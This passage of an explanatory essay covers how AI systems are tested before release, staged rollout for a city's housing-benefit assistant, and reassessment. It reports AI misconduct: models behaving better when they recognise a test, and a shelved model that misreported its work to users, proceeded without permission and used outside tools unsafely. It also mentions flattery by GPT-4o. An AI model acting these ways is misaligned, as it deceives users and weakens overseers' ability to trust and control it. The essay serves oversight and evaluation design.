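One remedy is to build tests from real conversations with users. A developer removes personal details and the old model's last answer, then has the new model write its own answer, which no user receives. Because real people wrote the user messages, the conversation contains fewer of the oddities that can help a model recognise an invented case.

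A replayed conversation, like the city's old applications, can't respond, so an agent's emails still need simulated replies, which can reveal that it is a test. Old conversations also contain only the uses that people had already found, and the people who wrote them may not want a company to keep their messages for testing, even without their names. To check whether the method works, a developer can mix replayed cases with new ones from live use and see whether the model can tell them apart better than chance.

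Where no usage data exist, testers can make the invented setting more realistic. UK AISI has developed a tool that does this by simulating the surroundings in which people would use a model. The tool builds on Petri, an open-source testing program.

Researchers can also use interpretability to check whether a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview's internal activity, then studied what the model did when researchers suppressed it. If misconduct rises, the awareness was probably making it less frequent. If nothing changes, the original result is more trustworthy, though the researchers may have suppressed only part of the awareness. A rise in misconduct isn't conclusive either, because the intervention could have disturbed something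 else in the model.

Detection has improved most clearly so far, as testers can now find some awareness of being tested that a model never writes down. The awareness itself has not declined, and on Anthropic's own measure it was higher in Mythos 5.2 than in the three other recent models compared. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

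That admission is useful to a buyer, but it would be more useful with figures. The city could require the company to report, next to every clean result, how often the agent mentioned a test and how its behaviour differed between the artificial and realistic versions. If the company has run only one version, the city should treat the agent's good behaviour as weak evidence. An improper email in either version should count in full, even if the agent wrote that the employer was probably not real.

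## From assessment to release: thresholds, staged rollout and reassessment

The city must now decide whether to switch on the housing-benefit assistant, and the test results are mixed. The assistant's hit rate was high enough to pass. But people with several employers were about six times as likely as others to wait needlessly, which exceeds the limit of twice as likely that the city had set.

### Five possible decisions

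The city could:

- release the assistant as it is and accept the delays
- release it with limits, for example by letting caseworkers choose by hand among applicants with several employers
- send it back to the company for a redesign
- delay until a silent trial has produced better figures
- abandon it and print the better application form instead

Nobody has measured how often caseworkers needlessly delay people with several employers when they choose by hand. The city should find that out before it settles on the limited release, even if that release looks like an easy compromise.

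A company that delays a release should state what would end the delay. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely halted work on a sexually explicit chatbot because it lacked data on how intimate chats with AI affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. That is a good reason to wait, but unless a company says what evidence it needs, outsiders can't tell a delay from a quiet cancellation, or know what to look for if the product comes back.

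Amsterdam made two of these decisions about its welfare model. It first redesigned the model, then abandoned it after the live pilot. A third attempt would have meant more needless investigations, and the city had no good reason to expect a fairer result because it couldn't explain why the bias had reversed.

### Why pass marks should come first

Before a test, nobody knows whether a strict pass mark will hold up the release. Once a system has failed, the people who want to launch it can usually find a reason why the failed measure was the wrong one. The city's officials would face the same pressure to dismiss a bad result if they had already announced the assistant in the local paper.

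Who decides also matters. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while taking different positions on whether to slow down.

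A company can also rewrite its own rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to revise the framework that same month, after its Astra model came close to the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. The company was adding safeguards at the time, including monitoring that used about 20 per cent more computing power, so it was not simply weakening its rules. Still, the worst time for a company to revise its own rule is when the rule starts to constrain it.

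Fixed pass marks can be wrong too, and they only cover what somebody thought to measure. No pass mark would have stopped the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for flattery. A sensible rule for the city therefore lets officials refuse a product that passes every test if something about it worries them, but does not let them approve one that fails unless the council votes to change the pass mark and publishes its reasons.

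### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

Zeff (2026) gives the reasons in a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

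This is good evidence that a test before release can stop a company from releasing a product it badly wants to sell. Evaluation awareness doesn't weaken that evidence much. We would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. But the company ran the tests, set the threshold and made the decision itself, and Zeff calls the case rare.

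If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor and tolerates a small decline each time, the declines can add up to a large one without any single release looking bad. The developer should also set a minimum standard that stays fixed across releases.

OpenAI had treated the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, differently. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and it expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The release slipped by some weeks, and OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on 3 September, although it had by then concluded that the model crossed the critical threshold. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so that they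 could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

A company can reasonably release a model that crossed a danger threshold and shelve one that misreported its work to users. The threshold in the framework triggers safeguards rather than a ban, and the company can reduce the danger of hacking skills by choosing who can use the model. Restricting access does much less about dishonesty, because even careful customers rely on the model's account of what it did.

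### How staged release works

In *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), Floridi, Cowls, King and Taddeo give the philosophical argument for releasing AI in steps. They ask developers to state a system's critical requirements, the conditions it must meet to work as it should, such as safety, in a form that a test could prove false. Tests can show that a requirement has failed but can't prove that it will always hold, because no one can test a system in every situation it will meet. Developers should therefore test the most critical requirements in protected settings first, move to wider ones only if nothing has failed, and stay ready to stop.

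As a procedure, this has five steps:

1. Write down the assumptions behind the decision to release.
2. For each one, choose a signal that would show it to be false.
3. Release the system to a small group.
4. Compare the signals with the forecast made beforehand.
5. Widen the release, pause it or withdraw the system.

Developers often skip the first step because the assumptions seem obvious. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. Even a rough version would help, because readers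 can challenge assumptions that are written down.

A signal is useful only if somebody sees it in time. OpenAI didn't learn that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). In a staged release, the next group of users could get access within that week.

The first group also has to resemble the later ones in the respects that matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the first organisations before paying users and developers, and kept its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That order makes sense for finding security problems, but companies with their own security staff can't show how the model would affect a lonely teenager.

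Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers anyone needs to run a copy) once it has published them. The release to a small group therefore has to come before publication.

### A plan for the housing-benefit assistant

Suppose the company redesigns the assistant and the new version meets all three pass marks in a silent trial. The city then introduces it for six months in one of its four district offices, chosen by lot. The office expects 2,500 applications, 125 of them from people with several employers, and will check 250. (These numbers are invented.) It makes a provisional payment within seven days of opening each check. Tenants without a written tenancy agreement can't receive provisional payments, so the office checks them only after their first full payment.

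| Assumption | Forecast | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant finds errors better than caseworkers do | 150 errors in 250 checks | 138 or more | Fewer than 125 |
| It seldom picks out people with several employers needlessly | 7 or 8 needless checks among 125 people | 9 or fewer | 16 or more |
| Checks don't leave tenants without rent money | No late provisional payments | 5 or fewer | 13 or more, or any eviction notice caused by a check |

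The office must meet all three conditions in the third column before it widens the release. Any single result in the last column stops the release. In any other case, the release pauses and the assistant stays in one office while somebody finds out what went wrong.

The first stopping point allows for chance. Caseworkers choosing by hand find an error in 45 per cent of their checks. If the assistant did no better, it would find fewer than 125 errors about 94 per cent of the time. If its true rate were 60 per cent, it would almost never find so few.

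The limits on needless checks are weaker because they depend on only 125 people. If the old problem came back and the assistant needlessly picked out 20 per cent of them, the office would very probably see 16 or more cases. But if the true rate were 10 per cent, well over twice the rate for other applicants, the office would still have nearly a one in five chance of seeing 9 or fewer. The city should therefore treat the first result as provisional and count again after the second stage, when it has more cases.

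The other three offices continue to work by hand, which gives the city a comparison for the same months. If a new form reduces errors everywhere, for instance, the assistant's hit rate might fall even though the assistant works as well as before. The office should wait for the full six months before judging the first two rows, because a few bad weeks can easily be due to chance. An eviction notice stops the release the same day, and the duty caseworker should be able to stop it without asking anyone.

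### When to assess again

An assessment covers one version of a system, used by particular people for a particular purpose. If any of these changes, somebody should check whether the old findings still hold. The city would need to check again if the company replaced the language model that reads payslips, if the council extended the scheme to students, or if the fraud department asked for the scores. It would also need to check after changes outside the system, such as a new employer giving many tenants a second job.

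AI companies have begun to write down similar triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the triggers include a check every six months, changes in capability from further training, and riskier connections to other software. It also reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable single incident with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A reassessment designed for disasters of that size would not detect a rise in evictions in one city, so the buyer needs its own triggers.

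Assessing everything again after each small update would be slow, and companies might put off useful fixes to avoid it. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device and the agency reviews at the same time. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for AI devices two years later.

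The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes that the manufacturer expects to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update to users. The third is an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes combined. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application. If the new version fails a test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan will often need a new review. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

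The city could copy this into its contract. The contract could let the company teach the assistant new payslip layouts if each version passes the original tests on applications the engineers have never seen. The company could not add tenants' credit records, or let the assistant reject claims, without a new assessment. The comparison should always include the first approved version, so that small declines can't accumulate. This approach works well for changes people can foresee, but it does little for a general-purpose model whose next version may have abilities nobody listed.

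### Does staged release experiment on the public?

Staged release exposes real people to a system whose makers admit they don't know all its effects. Critics object that this is an experiment, often on people who never agreed to it and may gain nothing from it. The people Amsterdam needlessly investigated during its pilot, for example, did not benefit.

Defenders of staged rollout reply that a full release is also an experiment, with more subjects and poorer records. That is a good reason to stage a release that will happen anyway. It doesn't justify starting a rollout, because the organisation could also withhold the product, and even a small trial of something useless wastes people's time. The argument therefore supports starting one only after earlier tests have given good reason to expect a benefit.

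Even then, careful defenders attach conditions. One is consent, which EU law already requires for real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. But consent doesn't protect everyone, since a tenant can agree to take part while her landlord and children are affected without being asked. To protect them, the trial must be reversible, meaning that the organisation can stop it and put people back where they were. Redress covers any harm that can't be undone. For example, the city could automatically pay a fixed sum for every late provisional payment, so that a tenant doesn't have to sue.

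The three conditions can partly make up for one another. If a needless check takes a tenant ten minutes and her rent still arrives on time, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out seem enough. If the check could lead to her losing her home, the city shouldn't run the trial even with her signed consent, because people who need the money may agree to almost any terms.
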